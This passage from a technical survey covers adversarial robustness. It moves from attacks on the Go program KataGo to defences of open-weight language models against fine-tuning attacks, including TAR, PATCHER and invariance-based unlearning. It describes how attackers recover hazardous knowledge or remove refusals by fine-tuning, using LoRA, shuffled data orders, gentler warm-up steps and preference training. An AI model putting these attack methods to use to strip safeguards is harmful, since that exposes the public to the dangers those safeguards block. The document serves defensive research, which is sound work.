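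One remedy is to keep old opponents in training. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes methods that draw opponents from a pool, which can include saved copies of earlier opponents. One of these methods, Policy-Space Response Oracles, repeatedly computes the best mixture of the strategies in the pool and then adds the strongest reply to that mixture. Once the pool for rock-paper-scissors contains all three moves, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, and no opponent can beat it on average.

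AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used this idea on a large scale and reached grandmaster level. It trained in a league, a large population of agents that included frozen copies of earlier versions, so a new version would lose games if it forgot how to beat them. The league also contained "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones.

A safety developer who replaces all the old jailbreak prompts with new ones risks the same kind of forgetting, which Dai and colleagues also saw in image classifiers.

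### Superhuman Go programs

Attempts to defend KataGo show that keeping old opponents does not guarantee resistance to new ones. KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human and learned mainly through self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that beats KataGo, even though amateurs can beat the adversary. The main attack, called cyclic, lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring.

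Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The table gives the attackers' win rates and their training computation as a share of the defender's, including the computation used to train any earlier attacker they started from. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

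| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| More positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
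| Nine rounds of training | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different architecture | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence, which starts a small share of self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers that beat it. One used a cyclic attack, and the other used the unrelated gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing.

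The developer then added positions from both attacks to the training data. The new cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older attacker, using less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo. This attacker won 75% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and still won 56% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much.

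For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds. In each round, the defender learned to resist the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With enough search, it beat the attackers from all previous rounds, so it had not forgotten them, probably because its training data still included the old games. But the ninth attacker, trained against the final defender, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits.

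Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not played any of the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the undefended program. The nine rounds had therefore made successful attacks harder to find, at least for attackers that started afresh.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The attacker's 467% in the table looks high partly because the new network had trained only briefly. Fine-tuning the original attacker to beat the new network took less computation than training that network.

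Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer networks. In games that began from known cyclic positions, the original adversary's attack succeeded against the combined network 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. They did not train a new attacker, and KataGo's adversarially trained networks had also resisted the original adversary before new attackers beat them. KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026, newer than any that Tseng and colleagues attacked.

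All nine rounds produced cyclic attacks, which a person would probably count as one attack family. Even an amateur can stop them by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring. But the defenders repeatedly learned to resist one version and then lost to the next. These versions are separate families by the standard that Dwork and colleagues' theorem suggests, because an available model resists one and clearly fails against another.

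In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer explains why there may be so many weaknesses. Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the condition of the surrounding groups and much else, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of such properties. Self-play rarely produces these positions, so KataGo has little data on them. An attacker that has found one weakness gains little by finding others, so each attacker adds only a small part of the possible positions to the training data. Ten properties with two possible values each would give 1,024 combinations, and nine rounds would cover few of them.

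Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They therefore recommend looking for ways to produce varied attacks with less computation, which is also a reason to generate adversaries for language models automatically.

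## Simulating fine-tuning attacks during safety training

When a developer simulates fine-tuning attacks, each simulated adversary is a whole training run. That takes far more compute than writing a jailbreak prompt or altering a picture, so developers have used only a handful of simulated adversaries.

### Self-destructing models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) aims to make adapting a released model to a harmful task as hard as training a network from random weights, so that an attacker would gain nothing from the release. In each round of the method, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task. The developer then changes the original model so that the fine-tuned copy does worse at that task, while training the original to stay good at a desired task.

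The researchers tested this on a very small language model that read professional biographies. They trained it to identify each person's profession while blocking it from learning to identify their gender. They also replaced every pronoun in the biographies with "they" or "their". When training simulated 16 fine-tuning steps per attack, the blocked model gave attackers almost no advantage over random weights, even with up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Training the model to hide gender without simulating any fine-tuning gave no such protection.

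The test was demanding in that each attacker tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the best. But it covered only one blocked task, and the attackers' data came from the same collection of biographies as the simulated attackers' data.

### The training loop in TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with eight billion weights, using a method they call TAR. Their main safeguard is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, which they measure with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The test uses safer questions as proxies for dangerous ones. Guessing gives a score of 25%, and the unprotected model gets 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right. They posted the paper in August 2024 and later corrected it. The results below for TAR's separate components come from the first version.

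TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, in which the developer trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations pointing in random directions, while the model still predicts harmless text well. This alone cuts biosecurity accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise the average back to 59.4%.

The developer then repeats a loop 750 times. Each time, the developer draws an attack from a small set, fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps as that attacker would, and measures a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy. The hazardous text for this measurement is text that the simulated attacker did not train on. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to lower the loss. The objective is

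$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim \mathcal{A}_{train}}\left[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,D_{TR})\right]+\lambda_{retain}\,L_{retain}(\theta;\,D_{retain})$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after the attack, D_TR for the hazardous text and D_retain for harmless text. The retain term, which keeps the model useful, is

$$L_{retain}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{retain}}\left[L_{LM}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

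L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), h is the model's activations, and θ₀ is its weights before the loop began. The second part discourages changes in how the model processes harmless text. Without it, accuracy on general knowledge questions was 49.6% instead of 54.9%.

This objective takes the average over attacks and not the worst one, so it has the same weakness as pooled training.

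Both phases are necessary. When Tamirisa and colleagues skipped the initial safeguard, biosecurity accuracy after attacks averaged 46.9%, compared with 31.3% for the full method.

### A shortcut through the attack

To adjust the original weights, the developer needs to know how changing them would change the loss after the attack. If the attack moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), the exact gradient is

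$$\nabla_\theta L_{TR}(\theta')=\left(I+\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta'}L_{TR}(\theta')$$

The term ∂Δ/∂θ describes how the attacker's steps would change if they started from different weights. Computing it means tracing back through all 64 steps, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR therefore uses a first-order approximation that drops the term. The developer computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original weights.

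The approximation can be poor. Suppose that each attack step removes 5% of a weight's distance from the value the attacker wants. After 64 steps, only 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, of any change the developer made to that weight survives, but the approximation treats all of it as surviving. In this example, it gets the direction of the effect right but overstates its size 27-fold, so much of the training could go into changes that a longer attack would erase. Tamirisa and colleagues justify the approximation by its results and by its use in earlier work on meta-learning, which usually aims to make a model easy to fine-tune.

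### Why entropy worked better than negated cross-entropy

A fine-tuning attacker lowers the model's cross-entropy loss on hazardous text. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The obvious defence, which Henderson and colleagues used, is to train on the negative of this loss, so that the developer raises what the attacker lowers. They had to add a correction, because a model choosing between two answers can raise its loss by always giving the wrong one, which still reveals the right one.

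In TAR, the negated loss failed for a different reason. The model learned to make the attacker's loss spike during the first few steps, but it soon fell and stayed low for the rest of the attack. This happened even though Tamirisa and colleagues had capped the loss to keep training from diverging.

They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

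$$-\sum_{v} p_v\log p_v$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, which has 128,256 tokens in Llama 3. The entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, at log 128,256, or about 11.76. The developer maximizes the entropy on the attacked copy. Near the maximum, the model gives the correct token about the same probability as every other token, so the attacker's cross-entropy is also close to 11.76.

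With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress in any of its 64 steps. In one test with a 1,000-step attack, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7 and stopped falling after about 200 steps. Against an earlier unlearning method, the same attack needed fewer than 20 steps to reach the range where hazardous knowledge usually returns. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that a defence should keep the attacker's loss high throughout the attack, since raising only its starting point gives little protection. They support their preference for entropy with this comparison of training curves, but do not prove that it is better.

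### Six adversaries in training and 26 in testing

For biosecurity, the simulated attackers fine-tune on biology text from a large web collection, machine-written biology conversations, or harmless text followed by the biology text. Each of these three options is used with two learning rates, which makes six adversaries. The table compares them with the test adversaries in the corrected version of the paper.

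| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | 6 | 26 |
| Steps per attack | 64 | 500 |
| Optimizers | 1 | 4 |
| Learning rates | 2 | The same 2 and one ten times lower |
| Examples per step | 64 | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Weights that the attacker changes | All | All in 24 attacks, a small LoRA addition in 2 |

Twenty of the 26 test adversaries fine-tune on the same biology text as two of the simulated ones. Two of these 20 differ from their simulated counterparts only in running longer, and the other 18 also change settings such as the optimizer. Of the remaining six, two use only harmless text, two use hazardous text from a collection not used in training, and two combine harmless and hazardous text.

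The corrected paper also lists six simulated adversaries each for chemical security and cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues tested against 24 adversaries, but did not use an unfamiliar collection of hazardous text because they could not obtain one of similar quality.

The 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 simulated attack steps, though they include fewer than 750 different attacks. To save computation, TAR treats each stopping point along an attack as a separate attack. If the developer measures the loss at every fourth step, each run yields 16 attacked copies, and 750 runs yield 12,000. But the copy after 60 steps is nearly the same as the copy after 64, and the developer grades all copies from one run on the same text.

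Even the 750 runs are variations on only six recipes, with about 125 runs of each if the developer draws them equally often. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee would therefore not cover an attacker who uses a seventh recipe.

### What one more adversary added

Tamirisa and colleagues added the attack that starts with harmless text because it had broken an earlier version of their defence. In training, the attack switches to hazardous text at a random point, on average two thirds of the way through. They then compared models trained with and without this adversary, which is the closest they come to measuring how much one more simulated adversary helps.

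| Biosecurity accuracy after attack, % | Without the added adversary | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 26 test adversaries | 44.9 | 35.2 |
| The mixed attack itself | 58.7 | 29.7 |

These figures are from the corrected version. Guessing gives 25%, so training against the added adversary removed about half of the knowledge that attackers had recovered on average, and most of what the mixed attack had recovered.

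Much of the benefit must have come from attacks other than the mixed ones, which make up two of the 26 test adversaries. If accuracy fell by 29 points on both, the average would drop by only 2.2 points, but it fell by 9.7. Accuracy on the other 24 must therefore have fallen by about eight points on average. The mixed attack may have exposed a weakness that many of the other attacks shared.

The protection may carry over even further. The paper's appendix describes the test version of the mixed attack in the opposite order from the training version, with hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and harmless text for the rest. If that description is right, training on one order also protected against the other.

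This is a single comparison in one subject area, and the developers chose the adversary because it was known to succeed. An adversary drawn at random might add much less. The result is therefore better evidence that training can repair known weaknesses than of how fast resistance grows with the number of adversaries. It agrees with the oracle results, in which the learner learns only from attacks that currently succeed.

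Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attack, using 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They then fine-tuned each model on hazardous text for 1,000 steps. In every case, the attacker's loss plateaued and then dropped. Longer simulated attacks tended to raise the plateau and delay the drop. Tamirisa and colleagues chose 64 steps to balance protection against the compute required. For this ablation, they reported only the attacker's loss, and a low loss usually but not always means that the model can answer WMDP questions again.

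### Adapters, learning rates and lost ability

Both LoRA attacks largely removed the safeguard, which had been trained only against simulated attackers that used full fine-tuning. LoRA is a separate family by the domain theorem's criterion, because an available model resists full fine-tuning but fails against LoRA. By everyday standards it is a minor variation, since the data and the number of steps are the same as in other test attacks. The two LoRA attacks also take fewer resources to run than most of the attacks that failed.

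TAR was also weak against attacks that used learning rates unlike those in training. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that adding such attacks to training would fix these weaknesses, as it did for the mixed attack. This is plausible for each known weakness, but the developer would still have to wait for someone to find the next one.

The protection also made the model less capable. In the first version, accuracy on general knowledge questions outside biology fell from 67.3% to 54.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Cutting the weight on the tamper-resistance term to a quarter left general accuracy at 62.5%, but raised accuracy on hazardous questions after attacks from 31.3% to 40.8%.

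Legitimate users could still improve the model somewhat. After fine-tuning on economics texts, the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its accuracy on hazardous questions remained at 24.0%.

TAR did less to protect refusals. In this version, the simulated attackers used three learning rates to train the model to comply with harmful requests, and the tamper-resistance loss rewarded a preference for refusing after the attack. After fine-tuning on a different set of harmful conversations, the TAR model had an average attack success rate of 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any tampering, however, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak, with an attack success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

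### The same attacks with shuffled data

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on the published biosecurity model. They used the original code and settings, changed only the random order of the attacker's data, and ran each attack five times. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the unprotected model's accuracy.

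The original results were within the range of the repeats, so they were not false. But an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result.

Small changes to the attack made it more reliable. Qi and colleagues noticed that the attacker's gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, which caused a spike in the loss and may have damaged the copy. They reasoned that TAR might depend on this instability. An attack that began with gentler updates avoided most of the spike. Its loss then fell smoothly to almost zero, and it recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. The plateaus in the experiment on attack length may therefore be weaker evidence than they seemed, since that experiment did not include such an attack.

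Another attack used only the harmless biology text that TAR had tried to preserve, and it also restored much of the hazardous knowledge. That text doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge, so it is very unlikely to have taught it to the model again. Qi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was probably still in the weights and that the safeguard had made it hard to use.

An attacker could get around the first published model's safeguards without fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues put the test questions into the model's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. A second published model did not have this flaw but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

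The reruns revealed a fault in the original code. Tamirisa and colleagues had intended to shuffle the attacker's data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step could put the data back into a fixed order or reset the random seed to a default value. In the corrected paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that, because of this fault, every data order used in testing had also been used in training.

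This weakens the claim that the test attacks were unseen. A 64-step attack with 64 texts per step uses 4,096 texts, about two thirds of the roughly 6,000 biology texts available to the simulated attacker. If the order never changes, every such attack starts with the same texts. The test attackers used other optimizers or ran for longer, but their early steps could still resemble ones simulated many times in training. If TAR works mainly by disrupting the early steps, familiarity would help most there.

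Shuffling the fine-tuning data into a new random order is about the smallest change an attacker can make, smaller even than using a new prompt from a familiar jailbreak generator. If a model's resistance disappears after this change, it was resistance only to particular training runs. Counting optimizers, learning rates and datasets would not expose the problem, because runs that differ in all three can still share something else, such as the data order. Before calling an attack unseen, a tester therefore has to check everything it has in common with training, including details that nobody chose deliberately.

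The same problem can affect the test questions. Qi and colleagues also examined RepNoise, a defence that pushes the activations for harmful requests towards random noise. They found that 75.3% of its test examples also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. RepNoise, too, failed in some runs when they shuffled the attacker's data.

The corrected version of TAR runs each test attack three times with different random seeds and reports the average. The result no longer depends on one lucky order, but it still understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. The corrected version also makes narrower claims. The first version described resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while all the test attacks listed in the corrected version have 500.

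Averaging over adversaries has a similar effect. The first version tested 28, and only two of them used LoRA, so the most effective attacks had little weight in the average. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case and specifying which attacks a defence covers. They compare this to a rating that certifies a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *Tamper resistance* in this sense is a claim about a budget and a set of tools, and the evidence for TAR supports only a narrow claim. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues more generally that such defences remain easy to break.

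### One fine-tuning dataset or three

Simulating whole attacks is also slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, replaced them with a penalty taken from invariant risk minimization, with each fine-tuning dataset as an environment. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Their method adds the penalty to an existing unlearning loss, L_u:

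$$\min_\theta\; L_u(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert\nabla_{w}\,L_i(w\circ\theta;\,D_i)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert_2^2$$

D_i is the i-th fine-tuning dataset and L_i is the loss on it. The number w multiplies the model's outputs and is fixed at 1, so it leaves them unchanged. The gradient measures how much a slight rescaling of the outputs would lower the loss on D_i. If it is close to zero, rescaling would barely lower the loss, and fine-tuning on D_i should be less likely to disturb the unlearning, though the gradient covers only this one kind of change.

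The datasets need not be related to the hazardous knowledge. Wang and colleagues compared a version that used only school mathematics problems with one that used three datasets: the same problems, news classification and a test of common-sense reasoning. They added each version to two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and then fine-tuned the models on six harmless tasks. The table converts their results to accuracy on hazardous questions, where guessing again gives 25%. The second column averages over the six tasks and three points during fine-tuning.

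| Method | Before fine-tuning, % | During and after fine-tuning, % |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64 | 63 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 |
| RMU, three datasets | 33 | 36 |
| RMU, mathematics only | 32 | 35 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 |
| NPO, three datasets | 47 | 48 |
| NPO, mathematics only | 44 | 44 |

One dataset did at least as well as three. The difference for RMU is too small to matter. The six tasks include all three training datasets, but on the three tasks that neither version was trained on, the RMU versions were almost equal, at 35% with three datasets and 36% with one.

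The version with three datasets had trained on news classification and common-sense reasoning, yet after fine-tuning on these tasks, its accuracy on hazardous questions averaged 37.5%, compared with 33% for the version trained only on mathematics. Including the datasets later used for testing therefore brought no benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that using several datasets makes training harder because the unlearning has to be compatible with all of them.

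The penalty may simply make the model less sensitive to small changes in general. Wang and colleagues say it probably makes the loss smoother. It probably doesn't work by finding invariant features, because a single environment is too few for that by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. If the penalty does work by reducing sensitivity in general, the number of datasets matters little, because the method isn't learning about particular datasets.

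They also compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. For NPO, the cosine between the two was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly undid the unlearning. With the penalty, it was 0.09, so the two changes were almost perpendicular.

But harmless fine-tuning is a mild threat. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 60 examples of the text they had been trained to forget. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 32% to 64% for plain RMU and from 32% to 46% with the penalty. It ended lower, at 40%, for a method that trains the weights to tolerate small disturbances. The resistance learned from mathematics problems therefore carried over only partly to an attacker with relevant data.

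When Wang and colleagues used the hazardous text as the simulated dataset, the model resisted harmless fine-tuning less well than when they used mathematics problems. They attribute this to a conflict between unlearning, which raises the loss on the hazardous text, and the penalty, which pushes the model toward a state where further training on that text would change it little. TAR avoids this conflict by measuring its loss only after the simulated attack.

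On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on hazardous questions averaged 30% over the six harmless tasks with either the penalty or TAR, compared with 39% with NPO alone. Training took about two hours with the penalty and more than five days with TAR. Much of the resistance to harmless fine-tuning therefore seems achievable without simulating any attack. The comparison did not include hostile fine-tuning, which TAR uses simulated attackers to train the model to resist.

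## Longer attacks, fresher attacks and attackers who keep training

A developer who simulates fine-tuning attacks can use the available compute for many short attacks or a few long ones. TAR runs a new 64-step attack before each change to the model. Longer simulated attacks tended to make the model more resistant, but running several hundred steps for every change would take too much compute. PATCHER, a defence from June 2026, avoids this by running a long attack once and using the result for hundreds of changes.

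### An attack stored as a vector

PATCHER works in loops. The developer copies the current model, whose weights are θ₀, and fine-tunes the copy for 300 steps on harmful requests with compliant answers. If the copy ends with weights θ_att, the attack vector is

$$\delta=\theta_{att}-\theta_0$$

It contains one number for each weight in the model, giving the distance and direction in which the attack moved that weight. The developer then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on safe answers, with the loss

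$$L(\theta)=(1-\alpha)\,L_{safe}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{safe}(\theta+\delta)$$

L_safe is the usual cross-entropy loss on safe answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. The first term trains the model to be safe without an attack, and the second trains it to stay safe when the attack vector δ is added to its weights. δ stays fixed during these 1,000 steps. The next loop attacks the improved model and produces a new vector.

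Fifteen loops take 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps, a ratio of about one to three. In one timing comparison, PATCHER took 2.25 hours and plain safety tuning (training on safe answers with no simulated attack) took one hour.

The weight α sets how much the attacked model counts during training. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 steadily lowered the attack success rate, but at 1 the training became unstable and the model sometimes gave incoherent answers. PATCHER uses 0.5, which made the safe loss in the last loop almost the same with and without the attack vector.

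### Two sources of error

Because δ is fixed, PATCHER takes the same first-order shortcut as TAR and ignores how the attack would change if it started from different weights. It also adds a second approximation, because δ goes out of date as the model moves away from θ₀.

Two propositions limit the resulting error. Write z_T(θ) for the weights after T attack steps from θ. The developer wants the gradient g of L_safe(z_T(θ)) with respect to θ but uses an estimate ĝ. The relative error is

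$$\sigma=\frac{\lVert \hat g-g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

If σ is below 1, a small enough step based on the estimate still lowers the true loss. At 1 or above, the step might raise it.

Proposition 1 concerns a simulated attack of T_train steps when the real one will have T_test steps:

$$\sigma\le\eta\left[M_-T_{test}+M_+G\,(T_{test}-T_{train})\right]+O(\eta^2)$$

η is the learning rate. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the attacker's loss and the safe loss can change as the weights move, and G limits the size of the attacker's loss gradient relative to the safe loss gradient. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. The first term comes from the first-order shortcut. It grows with the length of the real attack, and a longer simulated attack doesn't reduce it.

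If ηM₋ and ηM₊G are both 0.0001 and the real attack has 2,000 steps, the bound without the O(η²) terms is 0.395 for a simulated attack of 50 steps, 0.37 for 300 steps and 0.2 for 2,000. These constants are invented to illustrate how the bound falls linearly as the simulated attack gets longer, until it is as long as the real one. With the same constants, the exact form of the bound in the proof reaches 1 at about 6,900 real steps, even if the simulated attack is just as long. Beyond that length, the proposition no longer guarantees that training helps against the full attack.

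Proposition 2 concerns reuse. If the developer computed δ from a T-step attack k defence steps ago, then

$$\sigma\le B+\eta^2M_-M_+\,T\,k+O(\eta^3),\qquad B=(1-\eta M_-)^{-T}-1$$

B is the error of a fresh vector. Reuse adds a term that grows with both the length of the attack and the age of the vector, so longer attacks go out of date sooner. With T = 300, k = 1,000 and both ηM₋ and ηM₊ at 0.0001, reuse adds only about 0.003 to a B of 0.03. If the two products are ten times larger, the exact bound is 0.35 for a fresh vector and about 2.4 for one that is 1,000 steps old. Whether reuse adds a little error or a lot therefore depends on constants that nobody has measured for these models. The proofs also assume plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

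### Longer attacks or more of them

PATCHER's defence was unsatisfactory when the simulated attacks had 50 steps or fewer. It improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps and then levelled off. Proposition 1 does not predict the levelling off, since its bound keeps falling at the same rate until the simulated attack is as long as the real one, which had 2,000 steps. The bound covers only the accuracy of the gradient, so other factors may limit the defence before then. Perhaps 300 steps are enough to reveal most of the directions in which this kind of attack moves the weights.

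They also changed how long each vector stayed in use. The total number of defence steps was fixed at 15,000, so replacing vectors sooner meant running more attacks. Each attack took 300 steps, and the counts of vectors and attack steps in the table follow from these two figures. The last three columns give the attack success rate in per cent on three collections of harmful requests.

| Defence steps per vector | Attack vectors | Attack steps | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
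|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 4,500 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |
| 500 | 30 | 9,000 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 200 | 75 | 22,500 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 |

This is one of the few curves that relate resistance to the number of simulated fine-tuning attacks. Increasing the number of vectors from 15 to 30 cut the average success rate across the three collections from 20.9% to 14.1%. Increasing it to 75 cut the average only to 13.1%, a difference small enough to be noise, and the rate on BeaverTails rose slightly.

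Doubling the number of 300-step attacks takes 4,500 extra steps, the same as doubling their length to 600. Since lengthening attacks beyond 300 steps helped little, a developer who has reached that length probably gains more from running another attack. Below 50 steps, lengthening the attacks probably helps more.

If failures fell in inverse proportion to the number of attacks, as in Dwork and colleagues' bounds, 75 vectors would have brought the average down to about 4%. But these vectors are far from independent, because every attack used the same method, random samples from the same harmful dataset and a starting point from the previous loop. By the count used for chatbots and jailbreaks, all 75 belong to one attack family. Some resistance did carry over between attacks, since later simulated attacks damaged the model's safe answers more slowly than earlier ones had.

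The table also doesn't separate the effect of the number of attacks from the effect of their freshness. With 75 vectors, each one is at most 200 steps old. A second version of PATCHER gives a rough indication of whether freshness matters, because it runs attack and defence in parallel, so its vectors are already out of date when they arrive. It did about as well as the standard version on AdvBench, at 19.0%, but worse on BeaverTails, at 26.1% compared with 18.1%. Freshness may therefore explain part of the improvement.

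### Familiar data and unfamiliar data

All the simulated attacks used one dataset. The main tests fine-tuned the defended model on each of three datasets for 2,000 steps, nearly seven times as long as a simulated attack. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters.

On the familiar dataset, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2%, compared with 56.0% for plain safety tuning. On the least familiar, it was 71.4%, compared with 76.1%. On a third dataset, it was 37.1%. Resistance learned from 300-step attacks therefore lasted through much longer attacks with similar data, but most of it disappeared on the least familiar data.

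The defended model lost protection unevenly. After the attack with the least familiar data, it fulfilled only 15.7% of the BeaverTails requests. The familiar attack data also came from BeaverTails, so the model may have stayed resistant to requests like those in its training data and lost resistance to others.

Changing the attacker's objective also removed most of PATCHER's advantage. In one test, the attacker first trained the model to prefer harmful answers to its own refusals, then used ordinary fine-tuning. The attack succeeded 44.6% of the time on average against PATCHER and 46.8% against plain safety tuning. With a different setting for the first stage, PATCHER did slightly worse than plain tuning, with attack success rates of 42.1% and 40.7% respectively. A higher learning rate also weakened the defence.

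These percentages also depend on who grades the answers. For the main results, a language model, Qwen3-Max, judged whether each response fully complied. By its grades, PATCHER cut the average success rate on the familiar dataset by 59%, from 51.1% to 20.9%. When four other language models graded the same kind of responses, the reduction was only about a quarter. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the rate was 21.6% for plain tuning and 16.9% for PATCHER. One person also graded 200 AdvBench responses and marked 51 as harmful. Qwen3-Max marked 54, including 42 of the same responses, which supports its grading to some extent, though the check rests on a single person. PATCHER lowered the success rate under all five language-model judges, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the main results suggest.

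The test attacks were also fairly mild because they mixed harmful examples with harmless ones, which in most tests were school mathematics problems. PATCHER's developers say it still struggles when all the attacker's data are harmful, and that more harmful examples weaken it further.

### Four models of a limited attacker

An attacker who holds the weights can train on purely harmful data and has no reason to stop after 2,000 steps. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and argue that all of them rely on a limited picture of this attacker. They sort the losses developers minimize into four templates.

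| What the developer trains against | Implied limit on the attacker | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded change to the weights or activations | The attack stays close to the released model | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning and three others |
| The model's current activations on harmful inputs | The attack needs the structure that training removed | RepNoise |
| A short simulated attack | The real attack resembles the simulated one | TAR, Booster, CTRAP, Antibody and Henderson and colleagues' method |
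| A trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour | The link survives further training | SEAM and SDD |

The fifteenth defence, KT-IPA, combines the second and third templates. PATCHER is not in the survey but would fit the third.

In outline, the first and third templates ask the developer to minimize

$$\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\varepsilon)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L\big(\text{attack}_K(\theta)\big)$$

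where ρ is the largest change considered and K the number of simulated attack steps. The developer chooses ρ and K before release. A loss that is low within distance ρ, or after K steps, can be high just beyond.

In the fourth template, the developer tries to make the attack destroy the model. SEAM, for example, trains the gradients for harmful and harmless text to point in opposite directions, so that a step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. But the training ensures this only for weights near the released ones. Each attack step moves the weights and changes the gradients, which may eventually stop pointing in opposite directions.

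By this reasoning, no template guarantees protection against a longer attack. Protection may still hold, because the loss could stay low well beyond the region the developer trained on. PATCHER, for example, resisted attacks nearly seven times as long as the simulated ones. Experiments are needed to determine how far such protection extends.

### Three times through the harmful data

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs. The attacker fine-tuned with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples in batches of eight, making three passes over the data in 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each run, a judge model scored the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1 for usefulness.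 They also measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average harmfulness score rose by 0.372. In most runs it rose during the first pass through the data, about as early as in an undefended model, so most of the defences did little to delay the attack.

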